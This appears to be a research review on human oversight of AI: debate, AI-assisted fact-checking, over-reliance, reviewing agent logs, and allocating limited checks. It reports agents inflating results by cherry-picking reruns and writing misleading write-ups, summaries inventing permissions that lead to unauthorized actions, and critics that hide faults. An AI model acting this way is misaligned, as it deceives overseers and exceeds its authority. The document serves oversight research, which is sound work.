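Debate has the clearest advantage when the deciding evidence is hidden from the judge and the debaters are good enough to find it. The opponent then brings out evidence that the judge's questions often miss. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, for example, debaters revealed pixels to a judge who could not see the image. When the judge already has the evidence or knows the answer, the opponent can help only by checking the work better than the judge can, which many critics fail to do.

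Certified quotes probably account for some of the difference between 58% and 88% among human judges. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. But practice may matter as much. Khan and colleagues trained their judges for weeks and kept 21 of the original 30. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every session. The people in the two 2026 experiments judged one debate each, and a review with untrained staff would probably get results closer to those.

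Making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time makes debate look better by comparison. If the consultant picks its own side, the judge's average accuracy can be higher than with debate, but the judge will miss more of the consultant's errors.

None of these studies compares a judge who can open the source freely with one who depends on what advisers choose to quote, while giving both the same amount of time. The closest are two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which Michael and colleagues describe. Judges could skim the whole story for 90 seconds and read one or two turns of debate, but the debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges paid little attention to the short arguments because they learned more from skimming. The judges in the 2024 tests with whole articles had no advisers, and the work in the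 programming and mathematics experiments was short enough to read in full.

A better experiment would give every judge the same ten minutes with a long story. Some would search it themselves, some would question a consultant, some would follow a debate, and some would follow a debate with the option to open the page around any quote. Access to the story could matter a great deal, judging by Michael and colleagues' figures. Their judges made about 25 mistakes in 96 consultancies, and in about 13 of them a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence. If opening the story had corrected all 13, accuracy in consultancy would have been about 87%, slightly above the 84% for debate. This is an upper limit on the gain from those 13 cases, since each judge would first have had to find the right passage.

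## What to show a human fact-checker

In most of those experiments, judges either could read the whole source or depended on what an adviser quoted. Human fact-checkers are usually somewhere in between, since both they and an AI assistant can search for sources. Whoever sets up the review has to decide whether to show them only the pages the assistant found, or also the passages it picked out, its reasoning or its verdict.

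In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested these options on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, which trained fact-checkers had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, copies out relevant quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence, which was a fairly good guide to how often the assistant was right.

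Overall, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. Human raters recruited online, who could search the web but didn't have the assistant, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues then looked for sentences on which people could still improve on the assistant, and picked out the 280 with confidence of 62% or less. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so this gain may be slightly overstated.

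They then recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, to rate these sentences and some others. One group had no assistant. Eight groups saw different selections from the assistant's work, such as search results alone, search results with quotes, a verdict with a confidence score, or everything at once. The last group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Software had certified the quotes by checking them word for word against the search results. All ten groups could also do their own research online.

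### Quotes helped and verdicts misled

Raters who saw search results and quotes were right 73.3% of the time on the 280 sentences. The paper gives the unassisted group's accuracy as 69.3% under one chart and 67.3% in its appendix. The lower figure fits the paper's other numbers better, and using it makes the gain six points rather than four. No other display produced a statistically significant gain. Raters scored 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with two opposed cases. The evidence for quotes is only moderate (p = 0.023). With nine displays tested, there was up to a one in five chance that at least one would differ this much from the unassisted group by luck.

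Separating the sentences the assistant got right from those it got wrong is more informative, because an assistant can raise average accuracy while making people do worse than they would without it on the cases it gets wrong. Bridgers (2024) explained this problem, called over-reliance, in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were available.

When the assistant's verdict was right, quotes raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters with quotes scored 64.0% and unassisted raters 61.5%, so the quotes did no measurable harm. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts scored higher still when the assistant was right, at 86%, but significantly lower than unassisted raters when it was wrong. They scored 69.8% overall, which implies about 45% on the sentences the assistant misjudged. Showing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also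 caused over-reliance.

The raters learned from a tutorial that the assistant made mistakes. Every display carried a caution, and each verdict came with a note that it could be incorrect. The confidence scores on these sentences were also low. In a further test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy, but raters still relied too heavily on the verdicts.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5. Eighty people judged claims that other people had written to fool readers. With only the claim, they were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and a short AI explanation raised it to 74%. People took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only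 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Giving them both took slightly longer than giving them the passages alone, and did not significantly improve their accuracy when the explanation was wrong.

| Experiment | What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Passages | 79% | 54% |
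| Si and colleagues | AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Si and colleagues | Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Si and colleagues | Two opposed AI explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Jain and colleagues | No assistant | 71% | 62% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotes | 79% | 64% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |

Whether to show the verdict depends on how often the assistant is right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotes raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. With effects of that size, the addition raises average accuracy only if the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the assistant's verdicts without a human rater would be more accurate still,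 so showing a rater the verdict is the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures.

This calculation is rough, because raters' own accuracy would change on easier sentences, but it agrees with what the researchers saw. At higher confidence, some fuller displays beat quotes, but the assistant alone beat every display. An overseer who doesn't trust the assistant enough to accept its verdicts automatically has even less reason to show them to a rater.

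### The model still chose the quotes

These results favour showing raters quotes chosen by a model while withholding the verdict. Raters who searched alone scored lower than raters who read such quotes. Search results without quotes may have added little because raters could find similar pages themselves. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group saw only the claim, which would explain why plain passages helped so much more there.

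The quotes may have been harmless in the cases the assistant got wrong because many of the quotes were good. Jain and colleagues counted a case as wrong if the assistant's final verdict was wrong, but an assistant can find the right source and then misread it. Raters in the quotes group never saw the verdict.

The assistant also made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone. Its developers had trained it on careful fact-checks written by people. The 64.0% figure is therefore evidence only about honest mistakes. Hiding the verdict would give little protection against a model that picked its quotes as selectively as the pipe agent picked its trials.

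The benefit of quotes didn't last into a later wave of the study, by which time the pool of raters had practised the task. Unassisted raters now scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, slightly higher than raters with quotes had scored in the earlier wave. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The comparison between waves is rough, because people could join more than one group in the later wave and weaker raters may have dropped out by then. Still, practice seems to have improved accuracy about as much as the best display had.

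### Knowing the answer before doing the research

The model's answer often cannot be hidden, because it is the thing under review. The pipe engineer has already read that the coating works. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how well people check an answer they have already seen. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

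In their larger experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving final probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

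The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on the questions it got wrong. This still happened in the second of two waves, when the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if its conclusion was wrong.

After this research, participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as someone who accepted every answer unread. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into, which didn't help. Experts judged that only about 40% of these questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

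Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored below 60%. The group was small and recruited separately, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, seeing an answer with a 75% chance of being right seems to have added almost nothing to what people could find out for themselves.

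Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for the rising confidence, but online sources may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which would raise their confidence too. A cleaner test would measure how confidence changes in people who research the same questions in the same way without knowing the AI's answer.

In a smaller experiment, 192 people each answered four questions by consulting GPT-3.5, without internet access. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them first read an argument for each of the two answers. This made no significant difference overall, but those who read the arguments did better on the questions the model had initially got wrong. That comparison was not planned, so it needs repeating.

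People overcame a wrong initial answer in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer by probing it in different ways. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Neither would help much if the model stuck to a consistent false story.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chat assistant outscored both the assistant alone and people without it. On factual exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they had sent the assistant more than one message. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer.

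Suppose a person checks nothing, but answers the 20% of questions they know for certain and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others, the pair will score 80%, five points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95% on both, the pair will score 96%, only one point more than the model alone.

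The message counts are weak evidence for this account, since people also tend to ask more about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in the story-reading task, where the assistant may have helped in some other way. In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues add that their null results cover only simple protocols and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

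### Arranging the screen

Suppose the pipe engineer uses a separate assistant to check statements in the agent's report. The assistant could first show one statement and a few verbatim quotes, with the full source one click away in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two source documents they could open on the same page. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% clicked on links to outside pages.

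A written explanation made people read less. Among participants who received only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also received an explanation. The explanations did not make people accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because checking two documents was easy. All the groups saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show the effect of hiding it. Warren and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to notice cherry-picked evidence when the documents are longer or more complex.

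The assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence score can stay hidden until the engineer has read the quotes and recorded a judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave a view before seeing GPT-4's answer, and this didn't protect them from bad advice, but they had done no research yet and their view was little more than a guess. Asking people for a judgment after they see the evidence but before they see the verdict seems more promising, although none of these experiments tested that order.

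Once the engineer has recorded a judgment, they can compare it with the assistant's verdict. If the two differ, the engineer can read the full source or ask a colleague to. The original judgment should stay on file, because an engineer who just changes it to match the verdict is over-relying on the assistant again.

Two opposed cases are worth considering when the reviewer already knows the model's answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, replacing a single explanation with opposed cases raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Plain passages did about as well as opposed cases where the explanation was wrong and somewhat better where it was right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opposed cases caused no over-reliance but didn't help when the assistant was right. However, they contained twice as much text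 as the next longest display, and the assistant hadn't been trained to argue both sides. So there is little reason to add opposed cases when quotes are available and the reviewer hasn't seen a verdict. The engineer has seen the verdict, and might at least ask for the best quotes against the report's conclusion.

None of this reveals a trial that both the agent and the assistant left out, so the engineer should still search at least once before recording a judgment. All of Jain and colleagues' raters could search, so the benefit from quotes was in addition to any benefit from being able to search.

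The number of reviewers may matter more than the layout. In a separate wave with search results and quotes, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences on average, and a majority vote of several raters was right on 84.5%. Some of those raters had taken part before, which probably raised both figures. Even so, voting added nine points, more than the quotes added in any wave of the study.

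## Reviewing the record of a long agent run

The fact-checkers in those experiments judged one sentence at a time. An engineer who has to accept a whole night's work from an agent also has a record of how the agent did it. That record has several layers, which can contradict one another because they don't all come from the same source.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser, puts most of these layers on one screen.

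| Layer | What produces it | What can be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent | It can omit things or present a guess as a finding. |
| Plan and step summaries | The agent | The agent may have departed from the plan, and a summary can skip the step that failed. |
| Description of each action | The agent | The action may not have had the effect described. |
| Commands sent and results returned | The software that runs the agent | A result can be out of date, for example if it came from a stored copy. |
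| Screenshots | The software, at intervals | The software may capture a page before it has loaded, or miss part of it. |
| Final state of the files, web page or shopping cart | The agent's actions, plus anything else that affects them | It can change after the run, and it doesn't show how it came about. |

The agent writes the first three layers, so agreement among them is weak evidence that any of them is true. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used Magentic-UI to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading more of the agent's text would probably not have revealed the mistake, but a few seconds spent looking at the cart would have.

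### Three studies of people checking an agent

The pizza order comes from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. Its participants ran three tasks at once, as busy users might, and could change the agent's plan or try again. The person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts. They failed in five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

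In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. An estimated price looks like any other number in a final answer, so a reviewer who reads only the answer has little reason to question it.

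Participants also found the full log long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. They asked twelve people, eight of them from the first study, to judge answers from finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants could also consult the full log with all three displays.

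| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. But participants' explanations suggest a reason for the flowchart's low score. When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows little except a sequence of plausible steps, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. The specification display also showed what the agent had failed to find, and one participant ranked it first for that reason.

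For the third study, the researchers built a display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted passages in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log.

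That small gain of two correct judgments came from right answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary log. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24.

The new display made people faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second saving gives g = −0.65. For accuracy, g was only 0.18. When people missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and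 3.6 with the old (g = 0.85).

Chance can strongly affect the results of a study this small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have helped a great deal or done some harm. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. That interval is based on eleven missed errors with each display and treats them as independent, even though the same person could miss more than one. The exact figures are unreliable, but the study gives no reason to think that people catch more errors with a tidier display.

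The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. A tick is a kind of verdict, and fact-checkers also relied too heavily on verdicts. Participants often checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

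### Guiding the reviewer to the source

A tool can also direct a reviewer to parts of the record without replacing them with the agent's account. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose one called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, builds the graph in three steps:

1. It divides the code or the log into pieces of evidence and keeps the original text and location of each.
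2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity. In code, a group consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if a record is incomplete, drop it, and compute the average from the rest". In a log, it consists of a request, the agent's actions and its response.
3. It collects related groups and links them where the record contains an explicit connection.

A language model then reads selected parts of the graph and reports decisions the user should check, with pointers to the evidence. Each piece keeps its source, so the user can open the original passage.

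Sun and colleagues tested the graph on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three software tasks of 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a program's description, and the model had to spot behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered. In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program's behaviour that its existing tests did not catch. In FeedbackTrace, they took records of real sessions in which a user had objected to a coding agent's decision, cut each record off before the objection, and asked the model to find that decision.

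The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the eight language models they tested.

| Task | Locating the evidence, without the graph | Locating the evidence, with the graph | Describing the problem, without the graph | Describing the problem, with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

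The graph helped models find the right place in the record more than it helped them understand what had happened there. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 with the graph, but its score for describing the change stayed at 0.60. Longer records were harder to review. On FeedbackTrace, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of examples for the shortest third of records, but 42% for the longest third. The graph recovered about 11 points of that 25-point drop.

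Even with the graph, these models missed about half of what they were looking for, and an engineer who opened only the flagged passages would miss it too. The scores measure language models, so they don't show that the graph helps a human reviewer. Sun and colleagues connected the graph tool to the coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed only because the program reused a stored response. In another, data reserved for testing had leaked into training and produced an apparent gain. Codex disclosed all five problems when it had the tool and none when it didn't, but five chosen cases can't show how often the tool would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

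Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, is for comparing many agent logs. Reviewers can search the logs, group them and ask questions about them. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explained that Docent can also turn a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattery, into detailed criteria that human experts can correct before anyone applies them.

One use of Docent shows why an accurate final score can mislead. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of computer tasks. In the logs, the newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points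 higher.

The reviewer's assistant can also select evidence badly. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents that analyse logs may cherry-pick examples and present a misleading story, and that the final output won't reveal this. Docent therefore makes the assistant submit a plan before it starts. Some steps select logs with a database query, and others have a language model read them and cite specific passages. The reviewer can see the exact query and instructions, approve them, and later click from a conclusion to the log lines that support it. In a demonstration, Claude Code proposed to take 200 successful runs in order of their identification numbers and have another model score each for signs of cheating. A person can quickly judge whether that is a fair way to choose runs. Docent also lets users approve every plan automatically, which loses most of this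 benefit.

The UK's AI Security Institute has released a similar tool for following a single long run. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used it on an AI research exercise that generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The tool lays out the run on a labelled timeline, and a reviewer can trace each label to the part of the log it describes. The timeline showed a lot of routine work and paper-writing but little sustained effort to form hypotheses. Such an absence is hard to notice by reading extracts. But language models assign the labels, so a reviewer would still need to read some stretches of the log before relying on this pattern.

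### What developers choose to read

Most of this material goes unread in ordinary work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They usually gave it small tasks and reviewed the result afterwards, using four shortcuts.

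Many people judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One said of the intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does". The same habit misled people in the Magentic-UI studies, where a sensible plan made wrong answers look right.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests, and one thought that good enough tests would make it unnecessary to look at the code. But all 500 of the altered behaviours in SilentSwap passed the programs' existing tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, they are part of the output under review.

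A third shortcut was to skim the files, explanations and change summaries for anything odd. One developer checked that the agent's work matched the reasoning it had given, which can catch carelessness but not a mistake in the reasoning.

Developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month before, and said that every line "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

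Some developers reviewed far more carefully. One approved every line of code meant for a larger system because colleagues would ask exactly what the code did. Reviewing this way takes a lot of work, especially since developers felt they had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed a fault, in case it had changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not laziness. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many errors developers miss by taking them. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Skipping the log is easier to defend for a short task than for an overnight run.

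### What agents write about their own work

A long run often also contains summaries that the agent wrote to replace its own history during compaction. People seldom read these summaries, which can lose instructions, as in the inbox experiment, and can add permissions and restrictions that nobody gave.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often models' summaries contain unsupported restrictions or permissions. Small open-weight models carried out invented office and coding tasks, while a separate ledger recorded which actions were allowed and which needed approval. On tasks not used to develop the test, Qwen3-8B's summaries contained an unsupported restriction 1.2% of the time and an unsupported permission 0.1% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%.

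The rates are probably too low, because a case counted only if two AI readers agreed on it, and they read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Two people who checked samples of earlier labels found more cases than the AI readers did, though agreement between the people and the AI readers was limited.

False permissions were rare but could have serious effects. In one run, a manager approved a rename and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still listed the approval, subject to a condition about a maintenance window. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and in two of them it carried out the rename. Across 30 such summaries, the agent took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 restarts. That number fell to 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and to zero when the agent had the full history instead of a summary. A later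 set of tests showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Removing false restrictions had no reliable effect on new tasks.

Many of the restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On the new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. This is an easy fix if the written rules name every required approval, but otherwise it could discourage an agent from asking when it should.

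The problem also occurs in larger models, though they may behave differently from Chu's small ones. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries that two OpenAI models wrote during training. Some of the summaries contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's, and reports that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

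A reviewer therefore can't rely on an agent's report that it had permission, and has to check the original messages for the approval and for any later message that withdrew it.

The final write-up can be just as unreliable. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

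Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. If a useless method's scores vary at random, the best of twenty runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above the true average. The logs show that both models recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

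The write-ups explained the new methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. This comes closer to a model using true statements to cover a fault it had recognized than the earlier tests of selective truth did, although Owen and Bye can't tell how much was deliberate and how much was confusion. In a further test, GPT-6 Astra based its work on the human method without mentioning it. The method had probably been in its training data, and the model's log included a search for the method's abbreviation.

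### A reading order

The evidence favours starting with the outcome and working back, although nobody has tested a complete reading order against another. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Look at the final state before reading the agent's account of it. This means opening the cart, running the program or repeating the measurement. The pipe report has no cart, so the engineer would start with the folder of trials the agent saved, and would count eight.
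2. Read the final report and mark every important statement that the final state doesn't confirm. The engineer would see that the report cites only five trials.
3. Search the log for estimates, assumptions and searches that found nothing. These are easy to miss in a report, as the aquarium price was.
4. Trace the marked statements to the results that the software recorded, not to the agent's description of them. If a result may be out of date, fetch it again.
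5. Count the attempts. One good result means much less if the agent made twenty tries and reported the best.
6. List the actions that changed something, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and find the user's approval for each. The final state may look perfect even if the agent did something forbidden on the way.
7. Read the plan and step summaries last, and use them to find parts of the run that the earlier checks missed.

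The last step, reading the agent's account of its method, is still worth doing. In the second Magentic-UI study, people found it hard to judge an answer when they had lost track of how the agent reached it, and they went back to the full log most often when they used the specification display. An engineer who has already seen the eight trials can read the account for context and is less likely to accept the answer just because the method sounds sensible.

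## Dividing a fixed review budget and testing the result

An engineer who follows that order on a long report will not have time to trace every statement. Suppose the pipe agent has written a second report, with 400 claims, and the engineer can check only 30 of them. The engineer has to decide how many of those checks to spend on claims a critic suggests and how many on claims drawn at random.

### A procedure for one review

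1. State the claim under test and the smallest fault that would change the decision. One wrong temperature limit might rule the coating out, while a few misquoted figures might not matter. A narrow claim can make the engineer overlook something unexpected, such as a coating that contaminates drinking water, so it helps to keep a few minutes for reading without a question in mind.
2. Save the record where the agent cannot change it. A live record is more up to date. The engineer can have both by storing any page fetched later beside the saved copy.
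3. Let a model index the record. Plain text search is harder to slant, but an engineer who types "peeling" will miss a trial that reports "delamination". It is worth using both.
4. Ask a critic for a short, ranked list of suspect claims. A review without a critic is cheaper and can't be misled by one, but it will probably miss a lone fault.
5. Reserve some checks for chance. Once the critic's list is final, software draws them from all the claims that the engineer wouldn't otherwise check. An experienced engineer's hunches may beat chance, but a model can learn to predict hunches.
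6. Set the acceptance rule before the first check. Deciding afterwards leaves room for surprises, but also for good excuses. The rule might be to reject the report for any confirmed fault of the size named in step 1, and to judge its general accuracy from the random checks alone, because the critic chose its claims for looking bad.
7. Log what nobody examined. "Accepted" is easier to read than "accepted after 30 of 400 claims, ten of them random", but the next reader will assume that it covers all 400. The log should stay out of the agent's reach, since it shows where reviewers don't look.

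The engineer should do the random checks before opening the critic's list. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted faults. Some started from a ChatGPT review, which had found 42% of the faults on average. They ended with a median of 50%, the same as reviewers who started with nothing. The extra problems they reported were minor, and most of their comments were on lines ChatGPT had pointed to. Tufano and colleagues recommend inspecting the code first and using the automated review as a further check.

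A good list can still make review much more efficient. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by how much bias appears to have affected them. The top 5% of decisions included 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size. But a reviewer who read only that 5% would miss the other 45% of harmed candidates.

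*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority given to a possible error should depend on how likely it is, how much harm it would do, the effort needed to check it and whether anyone could act on the result. A temperature limit with a 10% chance of being wrong should probably be checked before a publication year with a 50% chance, even if it takes twice as long, because an error in the limit could do much more harm.

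### Thirty checks of 400 claims

If every check is correct and the engineer picks all 30 claims at random, the engineer has a 7.5% chance (30/400) of catching a false claim when there is only one. If 20 claims are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 80%.

Now suppose the engineer uses 20 checks on the critic's list and draws the other ten at random from the remaining 380 claims. A helpful critic lists any given false claim 70% of the time. If there is only one false claim, the engineer finds it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 10/380, or about 71%. A critic that hides faults fills its list with true claims, so only the ten random checks can find a false one. The chance that they find at least one is 10/380, or 2.6%, if there is one false claim, and about 42% if there are twenty.

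| False claims among the 400 | All 30 checks random | 20 from the list, 10 random: helpful critic | 20 from the list, 10 random: critic hides faults | Trust needed to prefer the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 71% | 2.6% | 7% |
| 5 | 32% | Over 99% | 13% | 23% |
| 20 | 80% | Over 99% | 42% | 65% |

If the critic is helpful with the probability shown in the last column, both plans are equally likely to find a fault. For one false claim, this probability is (7.5 − 2.6)/(70.8 − 2.6), or about 7%.

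So an engineer looking for one ruinous error should use the critic's list even if the critic is probably untrustworthy, because random checks would almost certainly miss the error anyway. If the engineer is worried about general sloppiness instead, random checks already work well, and a critic that hides faults could cut their success rate nearly in half. The engineer should then be about two-thirds sure that the critic is trustworthy before spending 20 checks on its list.

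An incompetent critic does no harm in this example. If its list is unrelated to where the faults are, checking 20 claims from it is as good as checking 20 at random. The engineer does worse than with random checks only if the list avoids the faults. A critic might avoid them deliberately, but a copy of the agent might also do so unintentionally, because it shares the agent's blind spots.

An even mix loses much of the benefit of a helpful critic. With ten checks from the list and twenty at random, the engineer has a 66% chance of finding one of twenty false claims when the critic hides them. But when the critic is helpful, the chance of finding a single false claim falls from 71% to 38%, if that claim is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. Good ranking would reduce this drop.

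The 70% figure is also optimistic for such a short list. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. To catch as many with 20 comments per paper, it would have had to rank its comments very well.

Using the list also leaves the engineer with less evidence about the report as a whole. Thirty random checks that find no faults rule out a fault rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, while ten such checks rule out only a rate above about 25%.

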